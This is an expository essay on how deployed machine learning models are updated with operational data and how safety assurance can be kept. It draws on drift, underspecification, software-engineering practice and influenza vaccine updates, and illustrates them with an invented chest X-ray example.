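# Updating machine learning models from data collected in operation: the missing precedent in software engineering and the requirements of assurance

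## Why deployed models are updated and what assurance means

A machine learning model is a mathematical function fitted to data. Engineers choose the function's general form, and a training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it, called parameters, until the outputs come close to the known correct answers on a large set of examples. A neural network that reads X-rays can have millions of parameters, and hardly any of them has a meaning that a person could put into words, so engineers judge a model mostly by testing what it does.

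After training a model, the developer deploys it, or puts it into service. As the model handles new cases, the organisation running it can record the inputs, the outputs, what later turned out to be true and how users reacted. These records are called operational data, and developers want to use them to improve the model. An update is any change to a deployed model's learned parameters. A locked model is one whose parameters stay fixed between deliberate releases. Updates create a problem because the tests that led people to trust the old model were run on the old parameters.

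In an invented example with realistic figures, a developer has trained a model on chest X-rays from hospital A to detect collapsed lungs (pneumothorax, in which air gets between the lung and the chest wall). In a test there, version 1 finds 90 of 100 collapsed lungs. Because the test included only 100 collapsed lungs, the model's long-run detection rate at hospital A could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 94%. The result also leaves out false alarms, so a model that flagged every X-ray would score 100 out of 100. Hospital B, whose scanners come from another manufacturer, now wants to use the model.

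### Ways of changing a model

Retraining from scratch discards version 1's parameters. The developer pools the old training examples with new ones from operation and runs the training algorithm again from a random start. This takes the most computing, and it works only while the developer still has the old data. Fine-tuning starts from version 1's parameters and trains them a little further on new examples, which might come only from hospital B. It takes less computing, but the model may lose some of what it could do at hospital A, because the new examples don't necessarily preserve those abilities. Researchers call the loss of an earlier ability through later training catastrophic forgetting. Ong, Struyven and colleagues (2026), in *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence*, treat retraining and fine-tuning as differing in scope and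 extent rather than in kind. A developer can choose any point between the two, such as by adjusting only some layers of a network.

Recalibration changes much less. Many models output a probability p, and recalibration passes it through a simple correction, commonly

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

Only the two numbers a and b come from the new data. *Learning from drops*, a 2026 paper on liquid biopsies in cancer research, explains that changing a alone corrects for a different base rate of disease, while changing b as well widens or narrows the spread of the predicted risks. As long as b is above zero, the correction never reorders patients. If version 1 scores a patient with a collapsed lung at hospital B below a hundred healthy patients, that patient will still rank below them after recalibration, and an alarm threshold low enough to catch that patient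 will also produce a hundred false alarms.

Recalibration has a good record where it applies. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (2021) found that every regular updating strategy beat leaving the model unchanged, and that refitting never outperformed recalibration and often needed much more data. However, the study tested models that predict patients' clinical risk, and its results do not automatically apply to a neural network processing new kinds of images.

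In online learning, the parameters change during use without a separate release for each change, so there is no obvious moment to approve a new version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) distinguishes conventional from dynamic updating. In conventional updating, the developer monitors little and acts when a problem comes to light. Dynamic updating adds constant monitoring but still proceeds by discrete updates. In continuous updating, new data routinely flow back into the model.

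### Drift

Developers update partly because they can make a model better and partly because the world around it moves. Drift is a change over time in the inputs a model meets or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Write x for an input, here an X-ray image, and y for the correct output, collapsed lung or not. The cases that arrive at time t follow a joint distribution with two factors:

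P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y|x).

P(x) describes how often each kind of image turns up, and P(y|x) is the probability of a collapsed lung given the image. Drift has occurred if the joint distribution differs between two times. A change in P(x) is usually called virtual drift, although it can still harm patients, and a change in P(y|x) is called real drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) uses the same terms.

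Hospital B's scanners change P(x) because their images differ in contrast and noise, but the correct answer for a given image stays the same. P(y|x) would change if radiologists agreed to stop counting very small collapses that heal untreated. The correct answer for an image with a thin rim of air would then change from "yes" to "no".

Oda (2026) argues in *What Changed?* that a change in P(y|x) calls for retraining, whereas a change in P(x) alone calls for collecting data or reweighting. Reweighting means giving more weight to the training examples that resemble the new inputs. Retraining when only P(x) has changed wastes labels, the correct answers that experts have to supply, and can make the model's probabilities less accurate. A change in P(x) shows up in the images, but a change in P(y|x) usually stays hidden until someone supplies correct answers.

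Hospital B does not fit Oda's rule neatly. A model only estimates P(y|x), and its estimate can be trusted only in the region of inputs where it had training examples. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) distinguishes drift concentrated in part of the familiar input space from "expansionary" drift into a region that earlier data never covered. In such a region, version 1's estimate may be worthless even if P(y|x) is stable. Reweighting cannot help where no old example resembles the new images, so the developer needs labelled X-rays from hospital B and probably has to do some training on them.

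Chest X-ray models have this weakness. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* (2023) describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes. Its developers tested it under sudden changes of scanner manufacturer, patient age and hospital department. Performance fell with each change, and the change of manufacturer affected the outputs most.

A real study of collapsed lungs closely parallels the invented case. In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained the same type of network separately on patients from each of three American hospitals, then tested each model on patients from all three. Every model was substantially less accurate on patients from the other hospitals. The researchers also compared performance for white and Black patients by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random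 patient with the condition above a random patient without it. On patients from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, the gap was 0.024 for the model trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the two trained elsewhere. Wu and colleagues attributed the results to differences between patients, although a comparison of whole hospitals cannot easily separate the effects of patients from those of equipment. Similarly, the scanners at hospital B in the invented case are the most obvious difference, but they may not be what causes the errors. A buyer might not learn of such a problem beforehand, because 93 of the 130 medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved from 2015 to 2020 lacked public information on whether anyone had tested them at more than one site.

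Real events seldom change only one of the two factors. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) allows for mixed drift, in which both change at once, and the COVID-19 pandemic was probably an example. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (2024) lists the pandemic's effect on models of hospital occupancy as a change in the relation. But it attributes the effect to sicker patients arriving while people with mild illness stayed away, which seems at least as much a change in inputs.

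### Assurance and the safety case

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers set out the grounds for that confidence in a safety case, a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions, that the system is safe for that use in a stated setting. *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) offers reusable patterns for such arguments about machine-learned components.

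A safety case for version 1 might have as its top claim that hospital A can safely use the model to move urgent X-rays to the front of the radiologists' queue. One supporting claim would be that the model detects enough collapsed lungs, based on the invented test result of 90 out of 100. Another would be that a miss delays a diagnosis but doesn't prevent it, because a radiologist still looks at every image. The argument assumes that the test images resemble those the hospital takes every day, and someone has to keep checking that they do.

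Updates and drift weaken different parts of this argument. After an update, the test results no longer apply to the model in use, because the 90 detections were made with the old parameters. Drift leaves the model unchanged but undermines the assumption about everyday images. Diethe, Borchert and colleagues (2019), who worked on keeping deployed models up to date at Amazon, observed in *Continual Learning in Practice* that engineers verify software when they deploy it, but the data keep changing and the verification lapses with time. Even a locked model can therefore lose its assurance.

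### The survey of 2019 and its claim

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, surveyed the methods then available for producing such evidence. They divided the life of a model into four stages:

- Data Management: developers collect, label and prepare examples, and set apart the data for training from the data for verification.
- Model Learning: they choose a type of model and train it.
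- Model Verification: they test the model on data that played no part in training, and sometimes prove properties of it mathematically. A failure sends them back to an earlier stage.
- Model Deployment: they build the model into a larger system, monitor it in use and update it.

Data gathered in operation flow back into Data Management, so the stages form a loop. In *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning*, Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence (2022) adopted the same stages to review practical deployment problems, but warned that the stages often overlap and are not a timeline.

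Ashmore and colleagues listed the properties that assurance requires at each stage. A deployed model should be Fit-for-Purpose in its particular system. It should also be Tolerated, meaning that the wider system can cope with an occasional wrong output, and Adaptable, which they defined by "the ease with which changes can be made" to it. Ease is an odd criterion for assurance, because a model can be easy to change even when nobody knows whether the change was safe.

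Ashmore and colleagues list twelve deployment methods in a table, and only two of them support updating. One is managing the update process, which means installing the new version safely. The operator of a self-driving car can park it before loading the update, or a system can run a live and a backup copy and change the backup first, with checks against corrupted or half-loaded files. The other is controlling fleet-wide diversity, or how much the units in service may differ from one another. Neither method tests whether version 2 reads X-rays well, so a manufacturer could follow both faithfully and still install a worse model. Ashmore and colleagues explained that the list was short because few manufacturers, if any, yet had large numbers of autonomous systems in use.

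A developer can treat each updated version as a new model, but must then repeat the whole of verification every time. The lifecycle allows this, and the survey lists many more methods for verification than for updating. However, Ashmore and colleagues expected models to change faster than ordinary software because operational data keep arriving. The survey also found gaps in verification. For instance, researchers could measure how much of a model's behaviour a set of tests had exercised, but could not say how much was enough.

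Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson concluded that "ML model updating using data collected during operation has no clear software engineering counterpart", and inferred that methods for updating are scarce and "typically unable to provide the assurance needed" to deploy Adaptable models in safety-critical systems. Both sentences are unchanged in the journal version (2021).

This claim dates from 2019 and is hedged ("clear", "typically"). Either part could also be wrong while the other holds, since software engineering might have a good precedent while the methods remain poor, or good methods might have appeared without any precedent. The survey also gives a reason to be cautious about saying that there is no counterpart, because it compares model updating to field-loadable software in aerospace, which engineers load into equipment already in service. The comparison covers the loading but not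 the step in which operational data determine what the new version will do, which is the step that lacks a precedent, if any step does.

The claim may have held up better in some fields than in others. In February 2026 Ong and colleagues still complained that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining, but they described updating and version tracking as well established in finance and retail. Bad updates rarely injure anyone in those fields, so routine practice there does not show whether assurance for safety-critical use has caught up. Each part of the claim needs testing against the methods of 2025 and 2026.

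### The risk of updating and the risk of leaving a model alone

The newest version of a model is not necessarily the best. Adding training data can lower overall accuracy, or accuracy for the group the model already served worst, and Hatherley notes that even changing the order of the training examples can produce a substantially different model. Users also have to adjust to each new version. A radiologist learns from experience when to rely on the old one, and in research that Hatherley cites, the joint performance of users and model dropped sharply after an update and recovered only as the users got to know the new version. Other software may also depend on the old model's outputs, and Diethe and colleagues point out that engineers may have tuned that software so closely to the old model that releasing an improved one becomes too risky.

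The US Veterans Health Administration provides a measured example of the opposite risk. Its Care Assessment Needs score ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the coefficients the algorithm had learned from 2016 data to each year up to 2020. Overall accuracy hardly changed. But among veterans at or above the 90th percentile of risk, the share who were admitted to hospital or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false positives rose by an estimated 18,288 people.

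Much of that follows from arithmetic. The score is a percentile rank, so about a tenth of veterans are in the top group every year regardless of their health, while the share of all veterans with the outcome fell from 3.8% to 3.0% over the period. When the same share is flagged and there are fewer true cases to find, more of the flags must be false. An update might not have fixed this. Recalibration preserves the ranking, and when Kolla and colleagues retrained the algorithm on the 2016 data without the inputs they suspected of driving the drift, the decline was no smaller. They recommend recalibration for small, frequent shifts and retraining for large, lasting ones, which is sensible if someone first works out what has shifted.

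Leaving a model unchanged can also forgo an improvement. In an international study of models that check the placement of breathing tubes on chest X-rays, researchers trained a model at one hospital after another without moving patient data between them. According to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Improving Medical AI Accuracy through Continual Learning* (2025), this improved accuracy by overcoming differences between the sites. Ong and colleagues report that the sequentially trained models generalised better than occasionally fine-tuned ones, and both did better than the original locked model.

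In the invented X-ray example, hospital B could use version 1 unchanged, but nobody would know how many collapsed lungs it would miss on the new scanners. Alternatively, the developer could train a version 2 on hospital B's images and release it to both hospitals. The figure of 90 out of 100 would then describe a model no longer in use, and the change would also put hospital A's patients at risk, even though nothing was wrong there.

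## What software engineering can and cannot lend to model updates

The claim of Ashmore and colleagues that model updating has no clear counterpart in software engineering can rest on four contrasts between changing a program and retraining a model:

1. Engineers judge a software change against a written requirement, whereas a model's data largely specify what it should do.
2. Boundaries inside software let engineers confine a change and keep their evidence about everything else, whereas retraining can alter every parameter.
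3. Regression tests, which check that a change has not broken what worked before, have known answers, and engineers understand what it means for tests to cover a program. For models there is no agreed measure of enough coverage.
4. People decide what a software change will do, whereas operational data partly reflect the behaviour of the system that gathered them.

All four contrasts are easy to exaggerate, because they tend to compare real models with an idealised picture of software. This example of a small software change that goes well is invented, like the X-ray model. A conventional program manages the radiologists' queue at hospital A. It marks an image as overdue after 60 minutes, and the hospital wants 30. The engineers first amend the written requirement. They then do a change impact analysis, working out which parts of the system, and which evidence about it, the change may affect.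 They search the code for every place that uses the time limit, find the queue screen and a monthly report, and list the tests for both. They edit the line that sets the limit, a colleague reads the edit, and they run a new test together with the old ones. The part of the program that stores images never uses the time limit, so the engineers can keep relying on its earlier test results.

### Requirements and data

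The amended requirement settles every case, so an image is overdue after 31 minutes but not after 29. *Machine Learning in Production* (Kästner, 2025), a textbook for software engineers and data scientists, contrasts a function that computes tax deductions with one that transcribes speech. A description of the first can simply point to the relevant part of the tax code, while a description of the second can name the task but can't settle when a transcript is good enough. "Flag collapsed lungs" has the same weakness. Developers can't write down the rule that leads from the image to the answer, so they use machine learning and supply examples instead. Ashmore and colleagues write that the data "encode the requirements". New training data therefore amount to a new requirement that nobody can read through and approve.

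The examples may also leave a great deal open. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this gap. Developers usually judge a model f by its risk, the average penalty ℓ for its errors on cases from the training distribution P:

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)].

Developers estimate a model's risk on test cases held back from training. D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same low risk. This is a problem when those models behave differently on cases from outside the training distribution P.

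A toy version of the X-ray model shows how this can happen. Let a = 1 if an image shows a rim of air around the lung, and d = 1 if it shows a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The model computes

score = w₁·a + w₂·d.

Suppose that at hospital A every X-ray of a collapsed lung also shows a drain, and no other X-ray does. Then a and d are always equal, so the score is (w₁ + w₂)·a, and training can determine only the sum of the two weights. Weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all work perfectly, and no test at hospital A can distinguish them. But an X-ray of an untreated collapsed lung shows air and no drain, and the three models give it scores of 1, 0 and 0.5. The model that relies entirely on the drain therefore misses untreated patients, who need the alarm most.

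D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They varied only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random elements of training, and then ran stress tests, which check behaviour that an ordinary test set does not. In every application, models with equally good ordinary scores diverged on the stress tests. If the training data had simply been wrong for the job, all the models should have failed in much the same way. Version 2 could therefore match version 1's 90 detections out of 100 at hospital A and still behave quite differently at hospital B, even if the developer had changed only the seed.

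There are two good replies to the contrast between requirements and data. One is that the software side of it is flattering. Kästner notes that comprehensive, formal specifications are rare in practice, and that engineers routinely make do with vague or missing ones by talking to one another and testing a lot. The other is that people can write requirements for models. The developer could demand that the X-ray model find at least 85% of collapsed lungs at each hospital (an invented threshold), or that its output stay the same when someone crops the scanner's label out of the corner of the image:

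f(x) = f(crop(x)) for every image x.

The developer can check the second requirement on thousands of unlabelled images, because the check does not require knowing whether a patient has a collapsed lung. The stress tests that D'Amour and colleagues describe are similar. A tester can measure the model's performance on subgroups of patients separately, test it on images from a different instrument, or alter individual images and observe how the output changes. Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google acknowledged that a model's behaviour is hard to specify beforehand, but still drew up 28 tests and monitoring needs for production systems.

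These replies weaken the premise but don't refute it. Kästner treats such checks as partial specifications and warns that developers usually can't list all the behaviours a model needs. Developers also enforce these checks differently from the specifications of ordinary software. If the queue program marked a 29-minute image as overdue even once, its engineers would call that a bug and fix it. But if cropping the label changes the model's output on a few images in a thousand, the developer will probably record the rate and decide whether to accept it.

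Kästner also suggests that training a model resembles requirements engineering, the work of finding out what users need, more than coding. If so, software engineering does have a counterpart to a model update, a change of requirements, which weakens the 2019 claim. But engineers check a changed requirement by reading it and discussing it with the people it affects, which is hard to do with a neural network's parameters.

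### Boundaries and entanglement

The change to the queue program took little work because the program was divided into modules. Engineers let each module use the others only through a declared interface, so compilers and linkers can trace which code depends on which without running it. A good change impact analysis depends on this tracing, as does the decision to keep old evidence.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google to describe how models weaken the boundaries between parts of a software system. Technical debt is the extra work that engineering shortcuts create later. Their central concept is entanglement. A model mixes its input signals, so changing one input can alter the weight it gives to all the others. Changing how data are selected or how the training algorithm is configured can have the same effect.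 They called this CACE, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also reported that tools for tracing data dependencies were far less common than tools for tracing code dependencies.

Even the toy model is entangled. Suppose that version 1 has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the developer retrains it with some X-rays of untreated patients, who have air but no drain. Training has to set w₁ to 1 to give these patients a score of 1, and since the weights must still add up to 1 for the old patients, w₂ falls to 0. For a patient whose lung has recovered but who still has the drain in, the score drops from 0.5 to 0, although neither the old data nor the new contained such a patient. The change happens to be an improvement, but the developer didn't ask for it, and a list of affected patients drawn up beforehand from the new data would have left this group out. In a network with millions of parameters,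 nobody could work out these side effects by hand.

CACE is too strong if taken literally, because every parameter can change slightly while nearly all outputs stay the same. But the developer has no way to know in advance which outputs will stay the same. The engineers of the queue program could show from the code that a change could not affect the image store, whereas the developer of a retrained network generally has to run both versions and compare their outputs.

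Entanglement also extends beyond the model. Sculley and colleagues describe a model that takes as input a signal with a systematic error. The model adjusts to the error in training, then gets worse when another team corrects the signal without notice. Similarly, if version 1's probabilities were too high and scheduling software had been adjusted to discount them, a well-calibrated version 2 could disrupt the scheduling. The X-ray model's team might not know that the scheduling software uses the model's outputs. Sculley and colleagues call such software an undeclared consumer.

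A decade later, researchers still cite the diagnosis but disagree about how to interpret it. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, lists CACE among the obstacles to maintenance. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) traces entanglement to poor separation of concerns in the model code, which suggests that better design could remove it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the metaphor of debt, because a debt can be paid off, and treats dependence on data and feedback loops as permanent features of applied machine learning. Each view seems right about part of the problem. Careful design can keep two models separate, or let a team see who uses its outputs. But the entanglement in the toy model comes from fitting two correlated inputs, so cleaner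 code would not remove it.

Large conventional systems have hidden connections too. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Its engineers presumably thought the code was no longer in use. Change impact analysis can miss such connections because the record of dependencies in large software is incomplete. Still, once engineers find the faulty lines, they can delete them. In formal verification, a tool searches for inputs that violate a required property. Ashmore and colleagues note that in ordinary software, engineers can trace such an input to a block of code or a sequence of steps. For models, they listed a general method for using failed tests to improve training as an open problem.

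A stronger objection is that a developer can build a modular system out of models. The simplest answer to the invented problem may be to keep version 1 for hospital A and train a second model for hospital B. A few lines of ordinary code would read the hospital's name from the image file and choose the model. Version 1's parameters would not change, so its test result at hospital A would still describe the model in use there. Sculley and colleagues recommend isolating models where a problem divides naturally, as it does between hospitals. However, the developer would have to test and maintain a second model, perhaps with fewer images to train it on. The arrangement also only postpones the difficulty, because hospital A will eventually buy new scanners too.

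Combining models is riskier than keeping them separate, because an update that improves one model can make the whole system worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models read every image and either can raise the alarm. One misses 10 of 100 collapsed lungs and the other misses 12 different ones, so together they miss none. An update to the second model cuts its misses from 12 to 8, but the first model also misses 5 of those 8, so the system now misses 5 collapsed lungs. Sculley and colleagues warn of this effect in general terms. Although the models were separate modules in the code, the system's safety depended on how their errors overlapped, which no software interface records.

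### Tests and coverage

After changing software, engineers rerun the regression tests, each of which pairs an input with a known answer. For example, a function that returns the next calendar date, one of Kästner's examples, must return 1 March for 28 February except in a leap year. If one test fails, they normally hold back the release until they have explained the failure.

They can also measure how much of the program the tests exercise. The queue program contains a rule that marks an image as overdue if it has waited for more than 30 minutes. One test with an image that has waited 45 minutes runs every line of that rule, so line coverage is 100%. But it never tries the case where the condition is false. Branch coverage counts both outcomes, so it requires a second test, for instance with an image that has waited 20 minutes. These measures are easy to interpret because tests cannot expose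 an error in a line they never run.

A developer can learn almost nothing about a neural network from the same measures. As Ashmore and colleagues note, a network typically performs the same number of calculations whatever the input, so a single X-ray runs practically all of its code and brings line coverage to about 100%. Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as the share of a network's artificial neurons that become active in at least one test. The gap that Ashmore and colleagues found here remained open in 2025, when Kästner concluded that no practically meaningful equivalent of line coverage had emerged and that it was still unclear whether a test set that activates more neurons is better than one that activates fewer. Deliberately searching for inputs that break a requirement usually finds more violations than trying to raise coverage.

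Software engineers might answer that their own measures are weak too. A program can pass tests with full branch coverage and still be wrong, because the tests may not include the value that breaks it. The share of written requirements that have a test would be a more relevant measure, but according to Kästner hardly anyone measures it, and in practice developers often stop testing when time or money runs out. Software engineers can also lack known correct answers to test against. To test a compiler, for example, they often generate random programs, run them through several compilers and look for differences in the results. This method has exposed hundreds of bugs without known correct outputs. It works poorly for models, because two models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, and when their outputs differ both may be wrong.

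Statistics lets a developer choose a test size that gives the precision the safety case needs, whereas code coverage offers no comparable guide. If version 1 had found 900 collapsed lungs out of 1,000 instead of 90 out of 100, the plausible range for its long-run rate at hospital A would narrow to about 88% to 92%. Kästner reports a rule of thumb that hundreds of cases suffice for a quick check and thousands give confidence in many models. But the calculation holds only for patients who resemble those in the test, and it describes only average performance. Another thousand X-rays from hospital A would make the estimate there more precise but provide no information about the untreated patients whom the toy model missed.

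The regression test is probably the easiest software practice to borrow. The developer can keep the 100 X-rays from hospital A and run version 2 on them before every release. Software engineering doesn't supply a rule for interpreting the result, because a good update may well find 93 of the collapsed lungs while missing two that version 1 found.

### Changes that nobody writes

The limit for overdue images changed from 60 minutes to 30 because the hospital asked for it and an engineer understood why. A coding assistant may have typed the new line, but somebody stated its purpose and could read the result. Records of use may well have prompted the request, for instance by showing that patients waited too long, but a person decided to change the software's behaviour.

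In retraining, people choose the data and the training procedure, and the data determine the model's detailed behaviour, including associations that nobody has noticed. The previous version of the model may have influenced some of those data. YouTube, in Kästner's account, used to recommend conspiracy videos heavily because the people who watched them tended to watch a lot of them. More recommendations led to more viewing, which strengthened the same predictions in later versions of the model. Sculley and colleagues use the term "direct feedback loop" for cases where a model influences the selection of its own future training data. They also describe hidden loops, in which two separate systems affect each other through the world, such as the trading models of two investment companies that react to each other's bids. Such loops make it hard to predict before release how a model will behave,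 especially when their effects build up slowly.

Conventional software also acts on the world. It has delivered overdoses of radiation and crashed aircraft, and Kästner points out that engineers responded with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which a system could do harm. That method carries over to models. People also keep considerable control over retraining. They can choose which records to use, have experts relabel them and refuse to release the updated model. Sculley and colleagues mention two technical remedies, adding some randomness to the system's choices and shielding part of the data from the model's influence. YouTube solved its problem by writing fixed rules around the model, which is a conventional software change. People therefore have some control over what an updated model does, but they do not decide each behaviour separately, and the records that shape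 its behaviour are not independent evidence about the world unless someone deliberately makes them so.

Kästner concludes that few of the challenges of machine learning are uniquely new to software engineering, and calls it an open debate whether they need new practices or only more rigour. Individually, the four contrasts support this conclusion, since each has a parallel in ordinary software. However, engineers usually make up for one weakness with a strength elsewhere. If a requirement is vague, they read the code and argue about it. If they suspect hidden connections, they trace them. They cannot read a retrained network in this way and can do little tracing, so they have to rely almost entirely on tests, which may come from the same records as the training data. The aircraft precedent from the 2019 survey does not help here, since it covers only the delivery of an update.

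### The yearly change of influenza vaccine strains

The vaccine industry has long used new data from the field to update its products. Influenza viruses change constantly. Bloom (2026), in *Near-real time mapping of the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza*, counts more than 45 mutations in 18 years in the main surface protein of one human type, H3N2. Vaccine makers have to keep up but can't repeat the full set of clinical trials every year. Each update follows a routine in which laboratories track the virus, experts recommend strains and national regulators approve the new vaccines. WHO issued its latest advice, *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2026), in September for the southern hemisphere's 2027 season.

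The routine for updating flu vaccines works by keeping most things the same. TGA's *Seasonal influenza vaccines* (2026), guidance from Australia's medicines regulator, limits the fast route to changes related to the new strains. A manufacturer that also wants to change its process has to apply separately. Even the strains are not all replaced each time, as Bloom notes.

Even so, TGA expects manufacturers of inactivated vaccines, which contain killed virus, to show with at least three batches of each new strain that the process still kills the virus and breaks it up properly. They also need to recheck the test that measures the vaccine's strength. In the finished product, they need to do this for the unchanged strains as well, because the new strain may interfere with their measurement. Under the European standard that the guidance cites, the virus stock used for production may be at most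 15 rounds of growth away from the approved virus. This limits the total change since approval, even if each round changes the virus only slightly.

Regulators require little clinical evidence for a change of strain in the flu vaccine. *An overview of the regulation of influenza vaccines in the United States* (Weir and Gruber, 2016) explains that a strain change in an inactivated or recombinant vaccine requires no new clinical data. The live vaccine, which contains weakened virus, requires a study in about 300 adults to confirm that the new strain is weak enough. In Europe, according to BioPharm International's *European Medicines Agency Updates Seasonal Flu Vaccine Guidance*, the regulator stopped requiring routine trials for strain changes and obliged manufacturers to monitor safety and effectiveness in use from the 2014–2015 season.

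A developer of the X-ray model could copy much of this. The training code, the type of network and the labelling rules would stay fixed, and only the data would change. The developer could train version 2 several times with different seeds and see how much the results differ, as a counterpart to testing three batches. After an update meant for hospital B, the developer would rerun the tests for hospital A, just as manufacturers check the strength of unchanged strains. Adding a hospital is similar to adding a strain. When manufacturers went from three strains to four, Weir and Gruber report, they had to show in clinical studies that the extra strain did not weaken the immune response to the others.

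The analogy with vaccines has several limits. A fixed manufacturing process gives vaccine makers a product whose important properties they know and can measure in each batch. Model developers do not get this control from a fixed training pipeline. D'Amour and colleagues trained models on the same data with the same pipeline, and the models behaved differently. Vaccine regulators can also use a stand-in for the outcome they care about, as when the US regulator accepts a particular antibody response as reasonably likely to predict protection by inactivated vaccines. The obvious stand-in for a model is accuracy on held-back test cases, but these models differed in behaviour despite equal accuracy.

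The vaccine routine doesn't guarantee that each year's update will work well, either. The northern hemisphere's strains are chosen in February for use from about October, and the virus may change in the meantime. Weir and Gruber put effectiveness at about 60% when the match is good and substantially lower when it is poor. Gounder (2026), in *This season's flu shot is a partial match again*, reports that the previous season's poorly matched vaccine still cut hospital admissions for influenza by about a third. A partly effective vaccine can still be worth having, but an X-ray model that suddenly found only a third of collapsed lungs could harm patients, particularly if radiologists had come to rely on it to order their queue.

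Vaccine regulators also know roughly when an updated vaccine needs new clinical trials. The 2009 pandemic virus was new, but it belonged to the familiar H1N1 subtype, so the US regulator treated the vaccine as a strain change. Trials that went ahead anyway confirmed that the usual dose was enough. For subtypes that have not recently circulated in people, such as H5N1, trials indicated that the usual dose may fail, so manufacturers need clinical data on dose and safety. Regulators can base this dividing line on biology and past trials, but nobody has drawn a comparable line for X-ray models. The scanners at hospital B might be only as different as another H1N1 strain, or as different as H5N1, and the developer would have to collect and label images there to find out.

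## What data collected in operation can and cannot show

The developer needs labelled images from hospital B, and the easiest to obtain are those that version 1 processes there every day. Records of that work could show whether the model is failing at hospital B and provide training examples for version 2. How useful they are for either purpose depends on how the hospital learns the correct answers, and the model influences that.

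### Detecting drift

A developer can look for drift in a model's inputs without knowing the correct answers, by comparing the contrast and noise of this month's X-rays with last month's, for example. But input drift is an unreliable sign of falling accuracy, because accuracy can hold steady when the inputs change and fall when they barely do. *Entropy Production in Machine Learning Under Fokker-Planck Probability Flow* (2026) tested a rule that retrained a model whenever the distribution of its inputs had moved far enough. On synthetic, financial and web-traffic data, the rule did almost as well as daily retraining with a small fraction of the retrainings, but on heart recordings (ECGs) it did much worse. Clinically relevant drift in ECGs often changes how the recordings for each diagnosis look, which can leave the overall distribution of recordings almost unchanged.

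Monitoring can also raise false alarms. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined 590,000 financial transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. Of the 428 features recorded for each transaction, 190 differed significantly between the first and second half of the data, yet fraud detection performance did not consistently decline. A monitor that tracked only the inputs would have raised an alarm about a model that still worked.

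Developers can run the same comparisons on a model's outputs. Suppose version 1 flags 10% of X-rays at hospital A and 18% at hospital B. The reason may be that hospital B has more patients with collapsed lungs. And if the model starts to miss ten more collapsed lungs a month while raising ten more false alarms, the share of images it flags does not change.

Errors can be identified directly only by comparing a model's outputs with the correct answers, which come late. *Validation is not enough* followed four AI systems in clinical use for 18 to 24 months without any change to their models. Outcomes in acute care typically arrived within hours or days, but for diagnosis and imaging they took weeks. The wait is longer for rare conditions. If hospital B sees five collapsed lungs a week (an invented rate), it needs 20 weeks to collect 100 cases, roughly the number needed to tell a detection rate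 of 80% from one of 90%.

Once the correct answers are known, software can monitor the model's errors for a change. ADWIN, a widely used detector, keeps a window of recent errors and divides it into an older and a newer part. It reports drift when the average errors in the two parts differ by more than chance would plausibly produce. The developer sets how many false alarms to tolerate.

### Retraining on a schedule or on a trigger

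Even a reliable alarm is not enough to decide whether to retrain. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) treats the decision as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the cost of the mistakes the old model would keep making. Comparing them also requires a forecast of how both models will perform.

Dasari compared the common policies in 3,933 simulated runs, on synthetic data, records of network intrusions and records of loans. One policy retrained the model at fixed intervals. Another did so when the recent error rate crossed a threshold, and a third when ADWIN reported drift. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times in a run, and a new model took effect only after a delay. In the synthetic runs the drift began halfway through. The correct answers then changed abruptly, changed gradually, or switched back and forth between two patterns. With a model that stayed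 fixed between retrainings, average accuracy after the start of drift in the synthetic runs was:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The fixed schedule outperformed the triggers under abrupt and gradual drift, which the triggers were meant to handle. It did worse under recurring drift, but by too little to rule out chance. The error threshold reacted to noise and used up 66–77% of its retrainings before the drift began, while ADWIN often failed to detect gradual drift. Under abrupt drift, the threshold policy's accuracy rose from 49.3% with the short deployment delay to 71.7% with the long one, because the longer delay kept it from wasting its retrainings so quickly. The design somewhat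 favours the schedule, since a policy that spreads its retrainings evenly is certain to have about half left when drift arrives at the midpoint. A threshold policy without a fixed budget would have wasted money on needless retrainings but still reacted to the drift.

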